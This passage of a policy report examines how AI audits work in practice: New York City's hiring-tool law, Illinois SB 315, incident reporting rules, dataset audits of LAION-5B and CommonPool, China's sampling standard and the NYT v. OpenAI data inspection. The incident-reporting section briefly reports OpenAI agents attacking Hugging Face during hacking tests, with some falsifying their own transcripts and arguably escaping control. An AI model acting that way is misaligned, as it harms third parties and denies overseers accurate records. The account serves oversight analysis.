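### How much the missing data could hide

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several it was missing for most applicants.

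To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the range within which each group's true selection rate could lie. If *n* applicants are known to belong to a group, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* other applicants have no recorded group, the range is:

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

The lower end of the range is the case where all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper end is the case where it selected them all. If a tool selected 45 of 100 women and half of the men, the published ratio for women would be 0.9. With another 50 applicants of unknown sex, women's selection rate could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, and their ratio from 0.6 to about 1.27.

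In the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing details, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. The calculation is deliberately extreme, because the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The tools may still be fair, but many of these audits could not establish that they were.

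Even without any adjustment, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8, and the law did not require the employer to respond. In a clear sign of confusion, 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, which should be impossible because every group is compared with the most-selected one. Auditors disagreed mostly about which groups to include in the comparison.

### What the city's reviewers missed

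A reader could have spotted a ratio above 1 at a glance, but the city had not arranged for anyone to read all the audits. Employers post them on their own websites and need not send the city a copy. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the reports for *Auditing the Audits*, partly because some employers or auditors had erased old reports by posting the new year's at the same web address. Enforcement depends on complaints, and few applicants know enough about an employer's software to make one.

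In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined 32 of the published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. They also tested the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

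Both teams reviewed the same published audits, so uncooperative employers can't explain the difference. Some of the 17 might prove lawful on closer inspection, but the department had not noticed that they needed it. It had a workbook for such reviews but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's own technology office. These were failures of procedure and expertise, and fixing them would have required fairly few resources. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

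The law has done some good. It created work for at least 11 auditing firms and gave researchers previously unpublished evidence about hiring software. Some auditors said it had made clients think seriously about bias, and one described it as a poor but necessary first attempt.

### What Illinois will require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits for any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

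From January 2027 these companies must register with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which will publish a list of them. Illinois avoids part of New York City's problem because anyone will be able to see which companies have registered, and because revenue and training compute are harder to dispute than how much weight a manager gave to a score. However, the penalty for failing to register is only $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees.

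From 2028 each company must publish a framework explaining how it deals with catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects the weights of unreleased models, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The Act therefore clearly covers internal use, whereas it is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act does.

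Each year an outside auditor will check whether the company has complied with these duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A company that promises little will find its audit easier to pass. If the company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This lets the public see when a company weakens its promises, but doesn't prevent the company from doing so.

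The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and can switch auditors the next year.

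The Illinois law gives auditors "all materials reasonably necessary", including full versions of anything the company has published with redactions. This clearly improves on New York City's law because it puts the duty on the company that holds the evidence. But the Illinois law does not expressly mention testing the model or interviewing employees, and a company could argue that neither counts as "materials". A company can also make auditors work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they could make it hard to compare one set of records with another. METR's team found out how much of the Hugging Face evidence it was missing by comparing records in this way.

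The Act's whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It bars companies from punishing safety staff who report certain dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but it does not list the outside auditor among those recipients.

### Which office reads the result

The auditor must report on whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the state attorney general. The company makes the redactions itself, and must explain what kind of information it removed and why.

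The two offices can also ask for access to the report, but the Act again specifies "with redactions". Elsewhere, the Act exempts any full version they hold from freedom of information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some full reports, though it is unclear how. Unless they obtain a full version, officials will read much the same document as the public. The Act does not direct either office to review the audit or judge the auditor's work.

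Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company can face them for skipping the audit or for failing to follow its own framework. An Illinois audit can therefore uncover problems that lead to a penalty, whereas Local Law 144 does not penalize a company for a bad ratio. But even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

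The Act sets no staff numbers or budget for either office, but it makes the registered companies pay the emergency agency's costs of administering the law, including any shortfall from earlier years. If the agency can find people who understand frontier models, it could therefore hire them without relying on the state's general budget.

### Reporting without audits in California and New York State

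California's SB 53 and New York State's RAISE Act do not require independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois audits with these two laws, which rely on documents that developers write themselves. Under both laws, companies publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while the RAISE Act starts in January 2027 and gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

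This costs a state less than auditing, but it works only if companies recognise an incident and decide that it counts. The attack on Hugging Face shows how much can fall outside the definition. Illinois defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways, and its definitions closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The attack fits none of the four clearly:

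| What counts as a critical safety incident | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person is hurt or killed | No known injuries |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion, as far as is known |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed | Arguably a loss of control, but no known injuries |
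| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Some agents falsified their own transcripts; the increase in risk is open to argument |

The last definition comes closest to covering this incident. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not trying to make them deceive the company. OpenAI could still have argued that the agents' actions fell short of "materially increased catastrophic risk", and under SB 53 the developer makes that judgment first. If no report arrives, the state can't tell whether no incident occurred or the company decided that one didn't qualify. New York City has the same problem with employers that post no audit.

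OpenAI's first alert, in late May, probably was not reportable either, because nobody had been hurt. Illinois's incident reports will have the same gap. Its audits could partly fill it, because the auditor must check whether the company followed its own procedures for identifying incidents and managing internal use. A careful auditor might ask why the tests continued after the May alert. But audits happen only once a year, so the auditor might not ask until many months later.

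### What a rigorous audit would take

Brundage and colleagues recommend their first level of assurance as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. SB 315 does not specify a level, only "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". No one currently does better than the first level, so a company could plausibly argue that the first level is enough to comply.

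An Illinois auditor is supposed to find gaps between a company's documents and its practice, which a first-level audit can miss. A second-level audit would cost $1 million or more, at least as much as the maximum penalty for a first failure to have an audit. For companies this large, the bad publicity would probably matter more than either sum.

The Illinois law also falls short of the proposal in other ways:

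| What the proposal recommends | What Illinois requires |
|---|---|
| Auditors set their own criteria and also judge the company against the law and industry practice | A check against the Act and the company's own framework |
| Four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI | Catastrophic risks only |
| New reviews after major releases or serious incidents, with automated monitoring in between | One audit a year |
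| Waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| Full reports for the board and, in some cases, the regulator | A redacted report for the state |
| A body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation | No such body |

The annual schedule may be the hardest of these to defend. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A company's decision-making changes more slowly, so checking it once a year is reasonable.

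Without an accreditation body, companies can shop around for a lenient auditor. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit listed companies' finances. Under the proposal, a similar "auditor of auditors" would supervise AI auditors, and the government would approve its standards. New York City had no such body, and one auditor there used random numbers. The standard for Illinois audits could rise automatically as best practice improves, but someone would have to enforce it.

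### When a government should do the work itself

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes, nearly all of them American, in industries such as aviation, telecommunications and finance. It divides each audit into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

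Governments tended to be more involved when the information was sensitive, checking compliance was expensive, the risks were uncertain, or outsiders could suffer serious harm. They also did more of the work in industries with only a few large companies. Where the stakes were lower, efficiency mattered more, and it made sense to use whoever already had the staff, skills and access.

Frontier AI meets all of these conditions, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public supervision would handle black-box tests and checks of governance and security. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of public employees, though they call their capacity figures rough. Their study describes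 who does the auditing in each industry but doesn't measure how well it works, so it is better evidence of what governments usually do than of what they should do.

On this reasoning, Illinois is right to have private auditors check whether a company followed its own procedures. But their finding often depends on the company's tests of its models. If a company's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can help make a biological weapon, and its tests miss this ability in a model, the company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. An Illinois auditor might notice that the tests were weak, but no public body has to repeat them. The federal testing centre could repeat them if the company agreed.

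Hiring software is better suited to private auditing, because the calculations take little computing power and the risks are familiar. Yet New York City's Local Law 144 failed, partly because the city did not supervise the audits properly. Private auditors can replace most of a regulator's staff for this kind of work, but the government still needs people who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

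Illinois would not need many people to check the audit reports. If ten companies registered and a specialist spent four weeks on each report, reading it, questioning the auditor and rechecking a sample of the evidence, the work would take 200 working days a year, or roughly one full-time job. The companies' fees could pay for several specialists. They would need the full reports and the auditors' working papers, but the Act does not clearly entitle the state to either.

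## Auditing public datasets of billions of items: LAION-5B and CommonPool

An auditor of a public dataset can start work without a contract, a subpoena or the maker's permission. LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The German nonprofit LAION released it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. DataComp CommonPool, released in April 2023, has 12.8 billion such links. Both come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web.

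In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse. Its researchers could not legally look at these images, so they depended on several other organisations. In 2025 a team of computer scientists and legal scholars looked for personal information in a sample of CommonPool.

### Searching for images that the auditor may not see

In August 2022, someone reported a suspicious LAION-5B entry to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, and waited seven months for an answer, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). A tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard later led the Stanford Internet Observatory to investigate. David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, began in about September 2023 and published his report on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), *Identifying and Eliminating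 CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), on December 20.

404 Media reports that viewing, searching for or possessing images of child sexual abuse is a federal crime in the United States, even if done by accident. So the researchers never viewed any, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Thiel explained how they worked without viewing the images in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

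To narrow the search, Thiel started with the images that LAION had rated most likely to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. LAION had already run a classifier over the images and published the scores.

He then sent those links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces an image to a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The service fetched each image itself, so none reached Stanford's computers. By default it accepted about five queries a second, so checking all 5.85 billion links would take 37 years.

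Stanford passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff can legally view them. C3P confirmed the findings and removed false matches. Thiel used the confirmed images to search for others, so any false match left among them would have led him to search for unrelated images.

Thiel's next search used embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise what an image shows. Images with similar content have similar numbers, so a computer can find an image's nearest neighbours without anyone having to look at it. In one segment of the dataset, PhotoDNA had recognised 27 images. Their neighbours gave Thiel 2,773 new candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA recognised 88 of those, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

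PhotoDNA can recognise only images already in its database. To look for new ones, Stanford used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, and sent the classifier's most likely finds to C3P. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children supplied a list of exact fingerprints, which Stanford compared with the fingerprints in LAION-5B's records.

According to 404 Media, the search found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The confirmed number is more reliable and amounts to about one entry in 5.8 million.

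### Who may look

Exceptions to the ban depend on the country and on who is viewing the images. Canada exempts some research, according to 404 Media. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) can download and view the images under an agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service. Two forensics researchers at Purdue University in Indiana have law enforcement status and work in a secure police facility with surveillance cameras and a protected network.

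The law is also unclear about the links themselves. Thiel told Hendrix he wasn't sure whether publishing a couple of thousand links to abuse images would be legal, even to help others remove them.

### Why random sampling would have found so little

Thiel could have checked images at random instead. If a share *p* of the items is bad, each random item is harmless with probability 1 − *p*. A random sample of *n* items then misses all the bad ones with probability

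(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

For a 95% chance of catching at least one, this probability has to fall to 0.05. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *pn* has to be about 3, which gives a simple rule:

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

With 3,226 bad items in 5.85 billion, *p* is about 0.00000055, so the sample needs about 5.4 million images, which would include three of the suspected images on average. Checking the sample with PhotoDNA at five images a second would take almost 13 days. To find 88 this way, Thiel would have had to check about 160 million images, which would have taken a year. The nearest neighbours took less than ten minutes to check at the same speed, because 4.5% of those still online matched.

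The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad item. If the detector misses half of them, the sample has to be twice as large.

Estimating how many bad items there are takes far more data than finding one. The uncertainty in a count of *k* rare items is roughly the square root of *k*, so an auditor who wants to be within 10% of the true number, with 95% confidence, has to find nearly 400 of them. For LAION-5B, that would require sampling more than 600 million images, over a tenth of the dataset.

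Random sampling lets an auditor estimate how common something is in the whole dataset and calculate how uncertain that estimate is. A targeted search gives only a minimum, because the unsearched parts may contain more.

### How many images the search missed

About 30% of the links Stanford checked were already dead, so a developer who had downloaded the dataset earlier might have trained a model on images that nobody could check any more. The search also started from LAION's classifier scores, so it could miss abuse images that the classifier had rated as harmless, unless they resembled known abuse images.

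Thiel thought the true total was probably 30% to 50% higher than the number he had found, but he told Hendrix that his gut feeling was two to five times that number. LAION (2024) rejected such estimates after checking the dataset against 16.2 million fingerprints from C3P and the IWF, plus 3,114 from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links and called this an upper bound because many were probably dead.

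LAION's check used fingerprints that LAION had made of the original images in early 2023, so unlike Stanford's, it could identify images that had since disappeared from the web. But these were exact fingerprints, which don't match if anyone has changed the image at all, even by resizing it. And neither C3P nor the IWF can supply fingerprints of images they have never seen.

By LAION's own count, the 16.2 million official fingerprints produced at most 1,147 of the matches. At least 1,089 links, nearly half of the total, matched only Thiel's much shorter list. Some of those may have been false alarms, but a check against the official lists alone would have missed all of them. The 2,236 is therefore an upper bound on the images in the dataset that these organisations and Thiel already knew about, and there could be others they did not know about.

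### Repairing the dataset

LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, the day before the report came out. It complained that it had heard about the findings from a journalist only a day earlier, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. The criticism is fair, because with earlier notice LAION could have taken the dataset down sooner. If an audit needs no permission, the dataset's maker has no right to advance notice, so the auditor has to decide when to warn it.

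The repair took eight months, until August 30, 2024. LAION had to wait for the lists from child protection organisations, which arrived in stages between February and April. With them, it could remove suspected links without opening any. Computing can't have been the main reason for the delay. An exact fingerprint of the type LAION mostly used takes up 16 bytes, so all 16.2 million from the organisations would fit into about 260 megabytes, and those of the entire dataset into less than 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

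Anyone with an old copy of the dataset could compare it with the repaired version and see which links were missing, so deleting only the links to abuse images would have given people a guide to finding them. Partly for this reason, Thiel had come to think that the LAION datasets should be scrapped. LAION instead removed tens of millions of other entries as well, most of them probably legal, so that the few thousand suspect links would be hard to pick out. About 5.5 billion entries remained.

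LAION also removed links to private information about children that Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, had reported. LAION found that many of the 399 links contained nothing sensitive, but it removed all those that were in its dataset. Human Rights Watch had found the links itself. No database of abuse images would have included the pictures, because they were legal.

Thiel praised LAION for significant improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. But LAION can't repair copies that people downloaded before the withdrawal. It can only urge them to switch to the new version or delete the entries it removed. Cleaning the dataset also doesn't change the models already trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from these models, and that there were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5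 alone.

Checking the images before release would have taken far fewer resources. Thiel thinks LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image if it had consulted a child safety organisation while assembling the dataset. LAION now recommends that other dataset makers consult such organisations.

### Personal information in CommonPool

Personal information is much more common than abuse images, and most of it is legal to look at, so a random sample was a sensible way to audit CommonPool. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded an official version in April 2025. It had 12.8 million randomly selected entries, 0.1% of the total, and they chose it because they lacked the storage space for more. If the average image is 50 kilobytes, the sample needs about 640 gigabytes and the full dataset 640 terabytes.

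More than a fifth of the image links no longer worked. For the remaining images, the researchers used software to read any text in them, then used a Microsoft tool called Presidio to search that text and the captions for names, addresses, identity numbers and other personal details. Presidio flagged millions of possible names, but it also mislabeled random strings of digits as bank account and identity numbers, so the researchers checked flagged items by hand before counting them.

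They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, American social security numbers and children's birth certificates. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition.

To count résumés and job application letters, the researchers searched the text in the images for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" and found 3,634 images that they could download. They discarded unreadable documents, obvious fakes and images of other things, which left 805. They then looked up the people named and kept the 168 documents that matched a public profile or news article on at least three details, such as a job title, a city and a university.

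Since the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, the best estimate for the whole is 168,000. The standard error of a count of 168 is about 13, its square root, so the usual 95% range would be roughly 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues give a wider range, 136,000 to 200,000, to allow for the greater chance that one of their several estimates would be wrong.

The estimate of 200,000 is probably too low, because the keyword search missed some résumés and the count left out people without a public profile. If all 805 documents were real, the full dataset would contain about 805,000 such documents.

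The second large estimate concerned faces. CommonPool's makers had run a face detector over the images, and the download software blurs the detected faces unless the user turns blurring off. To test the original detector, the researchers ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and confirmed that 854 showed real human faces. Most of the others were drawings.

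This means that about 0.85% of the images had escaped the blurring completely, or 100 million to 119 million images in the full dataset. Most of these faces were tiny, which makes the people harder to identify. But the estimate leaves out faces that both detectors missed, and images in which the original detector found only some of the faces.

About 102,000 image files in the sample had a hidden location field. The researchers checked 5,000 of these and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. At that rate, the full dataset would include about 29 million images with precise coordinates for where they were taken. About 6% of the files with coordinates also contained a person's name.

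The sampling rule explains why such a small fraction of the dataset was enough. Résumés appear once in 76,000 entries, so an auditor needs to check about 230,000 entries to have a 95% chance of seeing one. About 350 entries give the same chance of seeing an unblurred face. But if abuse images were as rare in CommonPool as the suspected ones were in LAION-5B, the entire sample of 12.8 million would contain only about seven.

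Staffing limited how much the team could check. A caption search for résumés turned up about 14,000 more entries, too many to check by hand. If each of the 3,634 images in the main search took half a minute to check, the work took about 30 hours. The same search of the full dataset would produce 3.6 million images, which would take one person almost 17 years to check. The audit also focused on English text, so it probably missed a lot of personal information in other languages.

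The exact number hardly matters for some legal questions. The GDPR covers personal data even if it is already public, so one genuine résumé shows that the dataset contains data the law protects. California's law exempts much publicly available information, so an auditor would have to find out who published each item and for what purpose. Hong and colleagues argue that a company that trains a model on CommonPool can take on these legal duties even if the dataset's makers are exempt. The audit can't show which companies have trained on CommonPool, since developers often keep their training data secret.

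### China's rule of 4,000 items

China's national standard for generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025, specifies in numbers how closely to check training data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

The standard requires companies to filter all their training data for "illegal and unhealthy information". This covers 29 kinds of risk, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, pornography, discrimination, and violations of copyright or privacy. A company must sample each source before collecting from it and again afterwards, and may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is information of this kind.

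An appendix, marked "for reference", explains how to check the result. For each type of data, such as text or images, an assessor examines at least 4,000 random items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The assessor also runs keyword searches, classifiers or similar tools on at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

At a minute per item, one person could examine 4,000 items in less than two weeks. That sample is large enough to test the rule. If 4% of the data is bad, the sample will usually give a figure between 3.4% and 4.6%, so an auditor can easily distinguish a dataset with 2% bad items from one with 6%.

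But it says very little about rare material. Even if all 4,000 items are acceptable, the sampling rule excludes only rates above about 0.075%. In a dataset the size of LAION-5B, that could still leave 4.4 million bad items:

| Random items checked, none of them bad | Highest share of bad items that is still plausible | Bad items this could mean among 5.85 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 176 million |
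| 1,000 | 0.3% | 18 million |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 4.4 million |
| 5.4 million | 0.000055% | 3,250 |
| 12.8 million | 0.000023% | 1,400 |

A sample of 4,000 items from LAION-5B would have had about a 1 in 450 chance of including any of the 3,226 suspected entries. Even if it had, the dataset could still have passed, because the standard allows up to 160 bad items in 4,000.

Checking 10% of the data by software helps more, because a tenth of LAION-5B would include about 320 of the suspected entries. But the software would have to recognise them, and the dataset would still pass the standard if 2% of the checked items were bad. For a harm as serious as child abuse images, a regulator would do better to require a check of every item against lists of known images, which LAION eventually carried out.

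The same appendix has a stricter test for data that the company was forbidden to collect. Website owners can forbid collection through robots.txt, a file with instructions for programs that copy web pages. (CommonPool's download software ignored this file when Hong and colleagues used it.) The assessor checks 100 items that the company collected itself, and none may break the rule. A company that ignored the owners' wishes for 1% of its data would still pass 37% of the time.

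### How filing gets companies to cooperate

The standard supports a filing system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies must file a generative AI service through the local cyberspace authority if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026). By October 31, 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services, 133 of them in the previous two months (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

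Because a company must file before it can release its service, it has to produce the evidence itself and has a reason to keep records of its data sources and answer questions quickly. Under the standard's assessment method, a missing record counts against the company, and the assessor doesn't have to prove that the data was bad. Italy's data protection authority didn't have this advantage with DeepSeek, whose app was already in use when the authority asked where the company's data came from. In China, DeepSeek helped to draft the standard, along with Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other companies.

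The system also covers companies that build on someone else's model. If the model has already completed a filing, the company only has to register its app locally. Companies had registered 955 apps and features this way by the end of October. Apps already on the market must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. A model developer that fails to file can therefore lose business customers as well as its own users.

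However, a company that needs approval has an equally strong reason to make its data look clean. To catch this, the authorities would have to draw their own samples. Rechecking 4,000 items for each of the 133 new services in two months would mean examining 532,000 items. At a minute each, that would take about 28 people working full-time, and more for services trained on images or audio as well as text. It is unclear how often officials draw their own samples. The standard allows an assessor to rely on the company's own sampling records for some checks, and CSET doubts how enforceable the stricter requirements are while Chinese companies are competing so hard and releasing models so quickly.

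Much of the content the system screens for is political speech that would be legal elsewhere. Another country could make release depend on an audit without screening for the same content. It would have to decide what share of bad data it can accept for each kind of harm, then choose a sample large enough to detect that share.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Auditors of text datasets often want to know whether the data contains a particular passage, such as a newspaper article, a medical record or the answers to a test. A random sample is almost useless for this, because it will probably miss a passage that occurs once in a billion documents unless it includes most of them.

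A computer can read through an entire dataset. At about four characters per token, five trillion tokens of English take up around 20 terabytes. A machine that reads a gigabyte per second can read them all in five and a half hours, which is fast enough to answer one question but too slow for thousands.

An index makes repeated searches much faster. A suffix array, one kind of index, lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the computer looks at the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase must be in, and repeats the step on that half. With five trillion positions, it needs only about 43 steps.

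Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced a search tool called Infini-gram in 2024. It uses such an index for datasets of this size and returns results in a fraction of a second. The text and index together take about 7 bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for five trillion tokens, which is storage a small research group can afford. Most of the computing goes into sorting the list, which is needed only once per dataset.

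An exact search will miss a passage if someone has changed a few words or translated it. Searching by meaning, as Thiel did with images, requires an embedding for each passage. If the auditor splits the text into 500-token passages and stores 1,000 two-byte numbers for each, the ten billion embeddings would take up another 20 terabytes.

Making the embeddings takes more computing power than looking them up. A small model with 100 million parameters performs about 200 million operations per token, or 10²¹ for the whole dataset. A processor performing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 2,800 hours. If the auditor rented 100 processors, the work would take a little over a day. At $2 an hour per processor, it would cost less than $6,000.

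Having a capable language model read all the text would be far more expensive. Even at ten cents per million tokens, one pass through five trillion tokens would cost $500,000, more than METR's team used in the entire Hugging Face investigation. It is cheaper to narrow the data with an index or embeddings first, then have a language model read the likely passages and a person check a sample of its answers.

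All of these methods require a copy of the text, which the developers of most leading models keep secret. A company could build the index itself and let auditors search it without handing over the data, but the auditors would need a way to confirm that the index included all the training data.

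## Inspecting training data a company keeps private: The New York Times v. OpenAI

Unlike LAION-5B and CommonPool, the text that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT is not available to download. On December 27, 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles. OpenAI says training on such material is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. The Daily News and other publishers brought similar suits, and the group calls itself the News Plaintiffs.

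To prove their case, the publishers needed to know which of their articles were in the training data, so they asked OpenAI in February 2024. OpenAI offered to let them search the data themselves, and told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools for searching it efficiently. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the disputes over evidence, ordered an inspection in a controlled environment. The resulting court filings describe in unusual detail what it takes to examine a frontier company's training data.

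### The terms of the inspection

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order* (2024) set out the inspection terms both sides had agreed on. The inspectors had to work in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, or at another secure place OpenAI chose, from 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. on business days. They used a laptop supplied by OpenAI and connected to a computer that held the data. If given notice, OpenAI would try to keep the data available around the clock so that long searches could run overnight.

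OpenAI provided search tools and a directory of the data. The inspectors could ask for other software, but they had to buy the licence, deliver the software a week in advance and get OpenAI's approval, which it could not unreasonably withhold. They also had to name each new inspector five business days ahead.

The inspectors could not bring phones, cameras or storage devices into the room. They could type notes on a separate computer and record the number of matches or the names of files, but could not copy training text into the notes. If they wanted an extract for a court filing, they saved it in a special folder, and OpenAI had seven business days to hand it over or object. OpenAI's staff could watch from outside the room, but only to prevent unauthorised copying.

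Anthropic agreed to a similar arrangement after authors sued it. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order re Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) covers the company's source code as well as its training data.

### What the inspectors did and what they lost

The News Plaintiffs and OpenAI described the first three weeks in a joint letter to Wang dated November 1, 2024. By then the publishers' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on the search. They had found millions of the publishers' works and did not know how many more there were.

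The data totaled several hundred terabytes. At a gigabyte per second, reading 300 terabytes once takes three and a half days without a break, or almost ten working days if the search can run only during office hours. An interruption can therefore waste a lot of search time. The publishers counted nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week and complained that OpenAI had shut down searches they had started.

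OpenAI blamed the publishers' consultants for overwhelming the system with badly formed searches. It said the disruptions stopped once the consultants managed the computer's resources properly, and that other plaintiffs had inspected the data without such trouble. OpenAI had installed hundreds of software tools at the publishers' request, but complained that they had also asked for map and audio programs, and for some programs that did not exist. Even by OpenAI's account, the inspectors needed engineers used to searching very large collections of files.

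OpenAI had given the publishers two virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software on a larger one. On November 14, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' search data on one of them, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024). By then or soon afterwards, the inspectors had spent more than 150 hours searching since November 1. Added to the earlier 27 days, that makes roughly 370 hours. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that the publishers had to redo weeks of work.

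OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* gives a different explanation. It says the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times should not have been storing its searches. According to OpenAI, no actual data was lost and the Times only had to run the searches again.

By both accounts, the training data itself survived. The inspectors could not have kept a full backup of their work elsewhere, because the terms did not let them take matching text out of the room. They could have taken counts and file names, which might have reduced the work they had to repeat.

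After the loss, the publishers spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run for them. They had also tried to avoid the search by asking OpenAI to admit which works it had used. OpenAI objected that the request covered nearly 20 million works and several families of models, amounting to almost 500 million separate questions.

### The sample of 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users. The evidence was in OpenAI's tens of billions of conversation logs. OpenAI kept most of the older logs in compressed form and said it could not search them for particular content.

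In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to start keeping all the logs it would otherwise delete. Wang (2025) notes in *Order* that the publishers had first raised the deletions in January. The order covered conversations that users had chosen to delete, and OpenAI publicly fought it as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI says it later restored users' control over their chats.

According to OpenAI, the Times at first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million because each additional record would take more computing and engineering time.

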